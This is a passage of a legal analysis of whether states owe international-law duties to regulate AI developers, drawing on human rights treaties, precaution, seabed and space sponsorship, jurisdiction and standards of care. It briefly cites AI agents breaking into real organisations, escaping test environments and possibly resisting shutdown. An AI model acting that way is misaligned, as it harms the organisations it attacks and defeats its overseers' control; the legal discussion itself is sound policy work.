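Human rights treaties offer another legal basis for a duty to regulate AI companies. Under the harm-prevention rule, a state owes its duty to other states, and lawyers dispute whether the rule covers software at all. Human rights treaties create duties to individuals, and these apply whether a person dies from poisoned water or because an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers.

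### The duty to protect people from private actors

Human rights treaties, like most of international law, place duties on states, not companies. A state must respect people's rights itself, for example by stopping its police from killing unlawfully. It also has positive obligations to protect people's rights against others, including private businesses. A state can therefore violate the right to life by leaving a dangerous business unsupervised, even if the state itself has killed nobody.

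The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that the United States ratified in 1992, protects the right to life in Article 6. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted that article in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. General comments do not bind states, but courts give them considerable weight. According to the Committee, states must use due diligence to protect lives against people and entities whose conduct is not attributable to the state. They need laws against all reasonably foreseeable threats, and they must continuously supervise private bodies such as hospitals, transport companies and security firms. A state can be in breach even if nobody dies. But the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not burden the state disproportionately.

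Courts have differed over how specific a threat must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights said police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. Few deaths caused by AI would meet that test, because officials could rarely identify the victim in advance.

The same court applies a broader duty to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. The Court held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such a site, whether or not any particular resident is known to be in danger. Training and running frontier models resembles this kind of activity more than it resembles a threat from a known attacker. The comparison is limited, though, because the danger at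 the tip was well understood, and an expert report had warned the Turkish authorities about methane two years before the explosion.

### The argument from extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply these duties to the possibility that AI will destroy humanity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is not zero, although scientists disagree about its size.
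2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The positive duties in the third premise are well established, at least towards people on a state's own territory. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that precaution applies to the right to life when the threat is not environmental. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in its general comment. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court relied on precaution when it found that Romania had not properly assessed the risks of an industrial site. Both examples concern the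 environment, and the Committee mentions precaution only in its paragraph on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The extension to AI is therefore an argument by analogy.

The first premise, that AI poses a nonzero risk of extinction, is almost certainly true but too weak to support a legal duty. Nobody can prove that a new particle accelerator poses zero risk either, and no court would order a state to regulate every activity that might carry such a risk. As evidence, Druzin and colleagues cite warnings from prominent researchers and a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war this century. The survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so it shows widespread concern but doesn't measure the probability.

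A better threshold comes from a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which Druzin and colleagues also use. The Chamber said a state must take precautions when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". AI can meet this threshold. Researchers have explained how a capable system might resist being switched off or pursue a badly specified goal, and in 2026 agents reached the open internet during tests and broke into real organisations. Those incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of an agent, but much weaker evidence that AI could end human life.

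### The legal status of precaution

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. It provides that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Declaration is not a treaty, but many environmental treaties contain similar language.

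International courts have moved towards treating precaution as law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a "trend" towards making it part of customary law. In 2024, the full Tribunal said that states must apply precaution when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The International Court of Justice included it among the elements of due diligence in its 2025 climate opinion.

There is also good authority against this view, much of which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a panel of the organisation observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a duty to take precautions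 against environmental harm, concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment.

Druzin and colleagues answer that environmental law was always meant to protect human beings, and that states have since used precaution in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The second point is stronger because it shows governments applying precaution to human health. The first proves little, since road traffic law also exists to protect human life but does not apply to aircraft. On the present evidence, precaution is well established in environmental law and has some acceptance in public health, but it has not become a general principle that automatically covers every dangerous technology.

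Even lawyers who accept the principle disagree about what it requires. On a weak reading, precaution only permits a state to act. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists. A state that restricted imported AI products could use that reasoning to defend itself in a trade dispute, but on this reading a state that did nothing would break no rule. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought precaution could also oblige states to act.

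The most demanding version of the precautionary principle would keep a product off the market until its developer had proved it safe. Druzin and colleagues think this would be logical for AI, since developers know the most about their systems, but concede that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in the *Pulp Mills* case.

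The argument would be stronger if it derived the duty from the right to life and used precaution only to decide how much evidence a government may demand before it acts. The Seabed Disputes Chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that ignores plausible signs of danger has not taken reasonable care. The Chamber was considering states that sponsor seabed miners, under mining regulations that expressly required precaution, so applying its reasoning to AI also requires an analogy. But that analogy is easier to defend than the claim that precaution binds every state in every field.

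### Duties without a known probability

A legal duty does not depend on a numerical estimate of the risk. Turkey, for example, had a duty to supervise the Istanbul tip whether or not anyone had calculated the odds of an explosion. But courts hesitate when a danger is distant or hard to connect to the people who complain.

Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas that could make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered the threat under the right to life, but its majority found no violation of that right, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The Committee did find violations of their rights to private and family life and to their culture. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland*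 (1997), neighbours of a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence. The European Court rejected their complaint because they had not shown that they personally faced a serious, specific and imminent danger. A person complaining about extinction risk would face the same difficulty, because the danger is no more specific to them than to anyone else.

A government's duty is even harder to define when the size of the risk is unknown. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the existential danger, so regulation aimed at that danger should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, which means choosing the cheapest measure that works. In their reading, it does not require governments to weigh the danger against the benefits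 of the activity. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

This is a good answer to the claim that governments may do nothing. But a court could not use it to decide whether a state must forbid developers to train larger models or need only require them to report incidents. The Human Rights Committee's limit on disproportionate burdens also requires some weighing of burdens against dangers. If a risk is unquantified, a court could confidently find at most a duty to investigate it, obtain information from developers and adopt affordable safeguards. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for later work.

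Much of this difficulty disappears if the argument starts from ordinary deaths. It is already reasonably foreseeable that an agent could disable a hospital's systems and that patients could die. A state's duty to protect them follows from established law on dangerous private activities, without any claim about extinction or any general principle of precaution. That duty would support many of the same rules on testing and supervision, but it would not cover an agent that only copied tax records. Victims in that case would have to rely on another right, such as privacy.

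### People in other countries

A state owes most of its human rights duties to people within its jurisdiction, meaning people under its authority or control, normally because they are on its territory. If an American company's agent causes a death in Ohio, the victim is plainly within American jurisdiction. Suppose the agent instead disables a hospital in Peru and a patient dies. Druzin and colleagues regard the developer's home state as responsible for failing to address such a threat, but human rights bodies disagree about whether that state owes the patient any human rights duty.

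The UN Human Rights Committee would probably say that the home state's duty to protect life extends to people abroad. Its general comment requires states to regulate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the lives of people elsewhere, and it expressly includes the activities of companies based there. It defines jurisdiction as power or effective control over a person's *enjoyment* of the right to life. *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2018) notes that this arguably goes beyond the usual test of whether the state controls the person. The patient's family would still have to show that the impact was direct, which could be difficult if another company had built the agent on the developer's model and a customer had then misused it.

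The United States has long rejected this view of the Covenant. Article 2 refers to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American governments have read this as requiring both. Harold Koh argued in an internal State Department memorandum in 2010 that the duty to *respect* rights extends to places and people abroad under American control. But he thought that the duty to *ensure* rights through protective laws, which is the duty the patient in Peru needs, applied only to people who were both on American territory and under American jurisdiction. The United States has also never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee.

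In its 2017 Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state could owe duties to people harmed across a border. It recognised the familiar grounds of control over territory and control over people. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* explains that the Court also added a further ground, effective control by the state of origin over the *activities* that caused the harm. ESCR-Net's *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* describes this as extending states' human rights obligations to people outside their borders.

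This test suits AI well, because the home state can inspect and regulate the developer when the victim's government cannot. If a company in Chile had built the agent, the Peruvian patient's family could argue that Chile controlled the activity and had failed to supervise it. They would have to persuade the Court to extend its opinion from environmental damage to harm caused by software, even though the Court stressed that jurisdiction over people abroad is exceptional. They could not use the opinion this way against the United States, which signed the American Convention on Human Rights but never ratified it.

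The main authority against the family is the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). A group of young people living in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The Court accepted that they were within Portugal's jurisdiction but not that of the other states. It reasoned that extending jurisdiction to those states would give states responsibilities towards people almost anywhere in the world. The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts.

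According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, the decision confirms that the European Convention requires control over the victim, however much control a state has over the source of the harm. The commentary describes this as odd because a state's harmful conduct may be attributable to it under general international law while the people it harms have no claim under the Convention. If a French company had built the agent, France would have had no control over the patient in Peru, and a complaint against France would very probably fail. A victim in Portugal could complain about Portugal's failure to protect its hospitals, but Portugal might have had no power over the French developer.

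The decision does leave some room for argument. The European Court of Human Rights assessed only climate change and did not decide how jurisdiction works for more localised cross-border environmental harm. An attack on one hospital is easier to trace than a share of global warming and has far fewer victims. Still, a lawyer would need to extend that reservation from pollution to software and then persuade the Court to consider control over the source of the harm. The Court's concern about unlimited duties also applies to AI, since people in nearly every country may use or encounter the same model.

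### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty written for AI could avoid some of these analogies. The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, has opened such a treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024). The convention aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and it is open to countries outside Europe.

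Each party must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3 requires a party to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. The party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which option it has chosen. A party that chooses other measures must still address the risks, but it has a great deal of freedom over how strict those measures are.

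The declarations so far show both approaches. According to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the European Union will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the European Union. The declaration would therefore do little for a foreigner harmed by a European model that its developer supplied only outside the EU.

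The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters because AI agents have already broken into real organisations during tests. A party could hardly argue that the convention does not cover such testing merely because the company had not yet released the model.

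None of these duties is binding yet, because the convention has not entered into force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met, so the earliest possible date is February 2027. Even then, it would bind the United States only if the United States ratified it.

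## Which state owes the duty

An affected state that can show a duty exists still has to show which government owed it. This is easy with a smelter or a pulp mill, because the plant and the officials who license it are in the same country. But an AI company may be incorporated in one country, train its model in a second and run it from a third.

A state can owe the duty because the activity takes place on its territory, because the company is incorporated or headquartered there, because the state controls the activity in practice, or because it formally sponsors the activity. The first three grounds come from general international law and often overlap, while sponsorship applies only where a treaty provides for it.

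### Territory

Territory is the best-supported basis for assigning the duty. In *Corfu Channel*, *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills*, the danger came from the accused state's waters or soil. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention also cover activities elsewhere under a state's jurisdiction or control. Under the commentary, however, territory is the dominant test, and the territorial state takes priority if several states have jurisdiction over the same activity.

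For an AI company, the territorial link covers the data centres where a model is trained, stored or run. The state where they are located can send in inspectors, seize records or cut off the electricity without another government's help. The link also covers work in the company's offices. If engineers and executives in California design a model and decide to release it, they do so on American territory, wherever the servers are.

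A government may not know what runs in the data centres on its territory, because their owners often rent computing power to other firms. This makes cloud providers a possible point of control. A developer can also move a finished model abroad by copying a file. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, observes that information technology is anchored in some state's territory, which gives that state jurisdiction over it, but that the harm it causes is hard to trace to control over any one territory.

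### Incorporation and headquarters

The home state can regulate the company itself. If its law requires developers to test their models and report incidents, the company's directors must comply even when the model runs on foreign servers. A government that can regulate only a data centre cannot impose these duties on the people who decide what to build.

A company's home state is not always clear. Besson notes that the international criteria for a company's nationality vary, and may point to the state of incorporation, the state of the registered seat or the state that controls the company. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, but its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Under a strict incorporation test, the United Kingdom would be responsible for supervising a company that Chinese officials are far better placed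 to supervise. Incorporation is therefore a poor test on its own, and a court would probably give more weight to the headquarters.

There is also a dispute about whether a home state must regulate what its companies do abroad. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give the cautious answer. Principle 2, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 1*, says that states *should* set out clearly the expectation that companies domiciled there respect human rights throughout their operations. According to its commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad. The commentary adds, as quoted in Global NAPs' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, that states are not generally prohibited from doing so. A home state may therefore regulate its AI companies' foreign operations if it has a recognised basis for jurisdiction, but on this view it usually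 breaks no human rights rule by doing nothing.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gave a much more demanding answer in *General comment No. 24* (2017). The Committee monitors the 1966 covenant that protects rights such as health, work and social security. It said that a state must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies it can control, including those that are incorporated or have their central administration or principal place of business there. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a reasonably foreseeable violation, even if the state did not foresee it and other causes contributed.

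The Committee also explained that a home state can reach foreign subsidiaries and business partners without policing another country, by requiring the parent company at home to use its best efforts to make them respect these rights. An American or Chinese developer could not then avoid its own government's rules simply by putting a foreign subsidiary in charge of its servers.

The comment is not binding, and the United States has signed but never ratified the covenant. China has ratified it, so the comment matters more for Chinese developers. Besson also criticises the Committee for replacing the usual requirement of control over the victim with control over the company that causes the harm. The European Court of Human Rights' climate decision supports this criticism.

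This criticism does not weaken a claim by one state against another. Under the harm-prevention rule, the home state's duty depends on its control over the source of the harm, not over the victim. If an AI agent disables a hospital in Peru, Peru's government may therefore have a better claim against the developer's home state than the patients do. Principle 2 does not defeat that claim, because its commentary describes only what human rights law requires.

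### Control over the activity

A government may also owe the duty because it can influence the people who create the danger. Besson points out that this control can be very loose. It need not be the effective control that would make a company's conduct the state's own, or depend on nationality or territory. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about Serbia's duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

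Control is a better basis for assigning the duty when the place of incorporation is misleading. For Alibaba, the duty would fall on China rather than the Cayman Islands, where the company is incorporated. A control test might also cover a government that finances a foreign developer and can persuade it to withdraw a dangerous model. Besson adds that a due diligence duty may require a state to use legal powers it already has, or even to acquire new ones, so a government with obvious influence over a developer could not rely on the lack of an AI statute as its defence.

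The drawback of using influence as the test is that it has no obvious lower limit. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which gives it some influence over data centres in many countries. Concluding that it must therefore supervise every model trained on an American chip would be a large step. No court has gone nearly that far, and a sensible court would ask whether the government could have done something useful about the particular activity.

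### The sponsor's duties in deep-seabed mining

Sponsorship removes much of this uncertainty because a government accepts the duty in advance. The most developed example is deep-seabed mining. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the "Area") and its minerals as the common heritage of mankind. A private company may explore or mine there only with a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority.

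In 2008, the Pacific island states of Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company's application to the International Seabed Authority to explore the deep seabed. Nauru could not afford to mine the seabed without private business, and it feared the costs if something went wrong. It told the Authority that a country mining its own land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor might lose "more than it actually has". The Authority's council recast these concerns as three general questions for the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Chamber answered them unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

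The Chamber explained that private miners need a sponsor because the Convention binds only states, while companies are subject to domestic law. The sponsoring state uses its power over the company to make the treaty's rules effective. A miner must obtain the sponsorship of its state of nationality. If another state or that state's nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. A state with either link becomes a sponsor only if it decides to, and it is free to refuse. If it agrees, it signs a certificate in which it "assumes responsibility" under the Convention.

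AI developers are in much the same legal position as the miners would be without a sponsor, although Druzin and colleagues think that human rights law might one day bind companies directly. Unlike the miners, a developer can start work without any government signing a sponsorship certificate.

The sponsor's main duty is to ensure that the miner obeys the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract. ITLOS treats this as a duty of due diligence, which requires the sponsor to make its best possible efforts. The tribunal described this as a middle course, reasoning that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the general principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

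At a minimum, best efforts require the sponsor to adopt laws and regulations and back them with administrative measures, which may include active supervision. These must be reasonably appropriate and remain in force for as long as the miner's contract does, and the sponsor must keep them under review. A private agreement between the government and the company is not enough, because outsiders could not enforce it against the government and might never see it. On this reasoning, a state that sponsored an AI developer could not meet its duty with a voluntary testing agreement like the ones the British government has with the major laboratories.

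The sponsor also has direct obligations, which it must meet whatever the miner does:

- It must help the Authority to control mining in the Area.
- It must take a precautionary approach and apply the best environmental practices.
- It must make sure that money or other help is available if the Authority issues an emergency order to protect the marine environment.
- It must give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation in its legal system.

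Environmental impact assessment falls under both headings. The sponsoring state must make the miner carry out an assessment, and must itself assess the effects and cooperate with the Authority in monitoring them.

The distinction affects when the sponsor is liable. A sponsor is not liable for a miner's breach if it shows that it took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance, but it cannot use this defence for a breach of its own direct obligations. A sponsor with an excellent mining law could still be liable for damage resulting from its failure to give victims a way to claim.

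The sponsor is liable only if there is damage and the claimant proves that the sponsor's own failure caused it, since the Chamber refused to presume causation. The Chamber also treated the miner's liability and the sponsor's as parallel, so a claimant cannot demand the whole sum from whichever is richer.

Suppose a miner does $100 million of damage and can pay only $30 million. If the sponsor's carelessness caused the damage, the victims can seek the rest from the sponsor. If the sponsor was diligent, it owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $70 million. Some governments had argued for residual liability to cover this gap. The Chamber found that neither the Convention nor customary law provides for it, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund instead. An AI treaty that copied these rules would have the same gap, and a small developer's agent could easily do more damage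 than the developer could pay for.

Nauru's concerns also raised the question of whether poorer sponsors should have lighter duties. The Chamber held that the general rules apply equally to rich and poor states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones in the hope of laxer regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The Chamber did allow some flexibility over precaution, which, under the Rio Declaration, states are to apply according to their capabilities. The precaution required of a state depends on its actual scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field.

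### Responsibility for private activities in space

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, as reproduced in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental bodies. The article also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

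*Responsibility in Space Law*, a page from the International Institute of Space Law, distinguishes three obligations in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. A state must ensure that national activities conform to the treaty, authorise and continually supervise private ones, and bear responsibility for what happens. The institute reads the article as attributing private operators' acts to the state, so a government that licensed a satellite company with great care would still be responsible if the company broke the treaty. Under the seabed rules, by contrast, a state that took proper care in sponsoring a mining company would not be responsible for the company's breaches.

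Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, traces this unusual rule to a Cold War compromise over who should be allowed into space. The Soviet Union opposed private activity there, while the United States wanted to leave room for it. They agreed to allow companies into space but make governments responsible for them.

Even Article VI leaves some doubt about which state is the appropriate one. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes how the duties can divide when a company is incorporated in one country and launches from another. The state of incorporation would be responsible for oversight under Article VI, while the launching state would be liable for damage under Article VII. A 1972 treaty sets out that liability in more detail. The same event could therefore be treated as one state's failure to supervise or as damage for which the other is liable.

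### Whether to copy these models for AI

No treaty requires an AI developer to have a state sponsor, and no government has accepted responsibility for its AI companies' conduct as states did for private space operators.

There is a good case for filling the gap. With a sponsor, an affected state would know which government to approach, and that government could not claim never to have heard of the company. The affected state would also no longer have to argue about whether the harm-prevention rule extends to software, because the treaty would settle the question. A rule like Article VI would help even more, because the affected state would not have to prove that the home state was careless.

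The comparison with mining fails because companies do not need an international body's permission to train a model on private servers in a sovereign state. A seabed miner needs a contract from the Authority, which can refuse a company without a sponsor. Space is a somewhat better comparison because companies launch from national territory and governments control the launches. But launches are few and hard to hide, whereas a popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, and a government would hesitate to accept responsibility for all of them. The bargaining position also differs, because in the 1960s the United States accepted responsibility in return for private companies being allowed to operate in space, while AI companies already operate without any such concession.

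*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to create the missing barrier. An international organisation would certify *states* whose AI rules met agreed standards, and member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. This resembles the aviation and shipping regimes more than seabed sponsorship, but it would give companies a commercial reason to stay under the supervision of a competent government. It would work only if the largest markets joined and were willing to refuse goods.

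*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of international schemes in general, arguing that politics is now too hostile to ambitious global coordination and that any such scheme must deal with national sovereignty. It argues that the United States should concentrate on governing frontier AI at home, and expects private governance organisations to work across borders more easily than governments can. The political objection is serious, but a private body's certificate would not make any state responsible, so a foreign government whose systems an AI agent had damaged would have no stronger claim under international law.

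### One model in four states

Suppose a company incorporated and headquartered in state A trains a model in state B and serves it to customers from a data centre in state C. An agent running on the model breaks into state D's customs database and corrupts it, stopping work at D's ports for two days. Assume that D has persuaded a court that the duty of due diligence covers this kind of damage.

State C has the clearest connection with the break-in because the agent was operating from its territory. *Corfu Channel* fits these facts well. But C's officials may have known nothing about the agent, and on the cautious view of the *Tallinn Manual*, they had no duty to monitor every network in the country. Once D sends them the times and network addresses of the attack, C must use the means reasonably available to it, such as ordering the data centre to cut the agent off and preserve the records.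 If C does nothing for a week while the agent continues, D has a strong claim against it.

State A could have done the most beforehand, by requiring the company to test how its agents behave when they reach a password screen, limit their access and report earlier incidents. A might argue that nothing happened on its territory. That argument is weak if staff designed the model and approved its release at the company's headquarters in A. It is stronger if the company is only registered in A and its staff work elsewhere. A would still have legal power over the company, but the state where the staff work would usually have more practical influence and so owe more.

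State B is the hardest to hold responsible. During training, it had to take care that the work on its territory did not endanger others, for example by guarding against agents escaping from a test environment or thieves stealing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Once the company had moved the trained model to C, B could no longer control how anyone used it. D would have to show that the danger was already foreseeable during training and that B should have acted on it then. If the company keeps a copy of the weights in B, B still has a duty to see that they are secure, but that duty has little to do with this incident.

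For the large American developers, A and B are usually the same country, and C often is too. The United States then has every link and cannot pass the duty to another state.

When the links are divided among several states, they can all owe duties at the same time, and one state's failure does not excuse another's. In its judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice said that a state cannot defend itself by arguing that its own efforts would have been insufficient, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. C therefore could not justify its inaction by arguing that A had let the company release an unsafe model. According to Besson, how the duties combine depends on each state's degree of control. A would owe most before release, when it could influence the design, and C would owe most during the attack, when it could stop the machines.

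Compensation is harder to divide. A's failure to regulate and C's failure to respond are separate wrongful acts, so each state would normally answer for its own contribution. Joint and several responsibility lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible states, but Besson explains that it applies under strict conditions, including that the states caused the injury by the same wrongful act. Besson suggests extending it to injuries that no single failure could have caused and that nobody can sensibly divide. The corrupted database might be such a case. Under a simpler rule in seabed law, states that sponsor the same miner are jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise.

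### Moving to a lax state

Suppose A now passes a strict AI law and the company decides to leave. The effect depends on what it moves. If it only registers a new parent company in state E and keeps its offices in A, the territorial link with A remains, and A can still regulate the people who build the model. If it moves the servers but not the company, A keeps its power over the company. A loses most of its influence only if the management and staff go too, which is expensive but possible. In 2025, Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. News reports mostly attributed the move to tension between China and the United States, so it is evidence that such companies can move, but not that they do so to avoid safety rules.

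When a company moves to another state, that state legally becomes its home state and must take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the state is able to do. Besson treats the capacity to act as a condition of the duty, reasoning that nobody can owe what they cannot perform. A country with no AI specialists in its government might therefore owe less than the United States would, which would give companies an incentive to move to countries less able to oversee them.

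The Seabed Disputes Chamber dealt with this incentive by holding rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard. It could do so because the Convention contained no exception for poorer sponsors and each sponsor had chosen to take on the role. A court could borrow some of this reasoning for AI. If E had advertised for AI companies and offered them tax relief, a court could fairly ask why E had not hired anyone to supervise them. The argument would be much weaker against a poor country that had done nothing to attract the company.

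A probably would not breach any duty merely by letting the company leave, since no general rule obliges a state to keep its companies at home. But A would remain responsible for its own earlier carelessness. If the company kept only a parent firm in A and ran everything through a subsidiary in E, A would still have to regulate the parent under the economic and social rights committee's approach.

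Even a strong sponsorship treaty cannot stop a company from going to a state outside it. In April 2025, The Metals Company, the Canadian owner of the firm that Nauru had sponsored, applied through an American subsidiary to mine the international seabed under a 1980 United States statute. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and its statute does not require sponsorship under the Convention. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave a far larger gap.

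Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light regulation, and shipping law offers a partial answer. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, which the economic and social rights committee mentions as a source of inspiration, both the state where a ship is registered and the state where it calls can inspect it. A country could similarly require tests of any foreign model sold to its residents, whatever the developer's home state does. This would give it some protection against products on its own market, but none against an agent run by a customer in another country.

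## How the required care rises with the risk

After identifying the government that owed the duty, an affected state must show how much care that government should have taken. No treaty settles this for AI, so a court would have to borrow from other fields. The best guides are two recent advisory opinions on climate change. ITLOS (2024) gave the first at the request of a group of small island states, explaining what the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of governments when greenhouse gases warm and acidify the oceans. The International Court of Justice gave the second in July 2025.

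### What the courts look at

ITLOS found due diligence hard to describe in general terms because the standard varies with the circumstances. It listed scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the risk of harm and the urgency of the situation, and it expected states with greater resources to do more. The International Court of Justice gave a longer list, partly because it included things that a careful state does, such as assessing risks and warning its neighbours. Four variables decide how much care a state owes:

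- what it knew or should have known
- how likely and how grave the harm was
- what it was able to do
- what scientific and technical standards existed at the time

The likelihood and seriousness of the possible harm raise the standard of care more than any other factor. The International Court of Justice has said that a state must take more care as either increases, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber said much the same in 2011. The Court and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) both called the standard for climate change "stringent". ITLOS based this on the high risk of serious and irreversible harm, and said the standard could be even stricter for pollution that damages another state. The stricter standard helps the affected state, because a home government has the least political reason to worry about damage abroad.

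Both courts also said that the standard is objective, meaning that a government cannot decide for itself how much care is enough. A government that set its own standard could hardly ever fall below it. ITLOS rejected the idea that an obligation of conduct is a soft obligation, saying that the content of the duty can be highly demanding and does not depend largely on a state's discretion.

In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns, while the United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state that owed it. According to the International Law Commission's commentary to its articles on prevention (2001), the arbitrators seemed to prefer the American definition and worried that the British one overlooked a government's duty to amend inadequate laws.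 If the United States now argued that it had treated AI companies as it treats any other business, an affected state could cite the American position in *Alabama* against it.

An objective standard still varies between states, because a court considers each state's resources among other facts. A government can therefore argue that it lacked the means to do more, but its own opinion that it did enough carries little weight.

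### What a government should have known

The International Law Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew, or ought to have known, when the activity took place. If no such observer could have seen the danger, later harm does not prove there was a risk. But an activity can be risky even if the people running it thought it was safe. An AI company's sincere belief that its test environment was sealed would therefore not settle whether the testing was risky.

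The Commission found it difficult to decide how much a government must know. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that in 1989 Julio Barbosa, who then led the work, proposed that a state should answer for an activity only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about it. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries objected, with the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, in mind. The American company Union Carbide controlled the plant, and the Indian government had little means of assessing its dangers.

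Their objection would be reasonable today from a poor country that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre. It is much less convincing from a frontier developer's home state, which can question the company's engineers and require it to hand over test results.

The Commission left the presumption out of its final articles, but its commentary says that states must take steps to find out which activities are dangerous. The International Court of Justice likewise said that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. It made an exception for a state that cannot obtain the information or act on it properly, for example because it lacks money. Ignorance is therefore a weak defence for a government that could have obtained the information.

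The duty also continues after an activity has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, or a structure that later research shows to have a weakness. Similarly, a model that seemed harmless on release may become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools or finds a way around its safeguards. The home state would then have to reassess the model, even if its original decision to allow the release was sensible. The state would still not be responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

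### Small chances of disaster

Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The test is the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and its magnitude. This definition covers the worst dangers of AI, which governments might otherwise ignore because they seem unlikely.

Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must do real, measurable damage to something such as health, industry or property. A very low probability of harm at this level falls outside the definition, but the worse the harm, the lower the probability needed to meet it.

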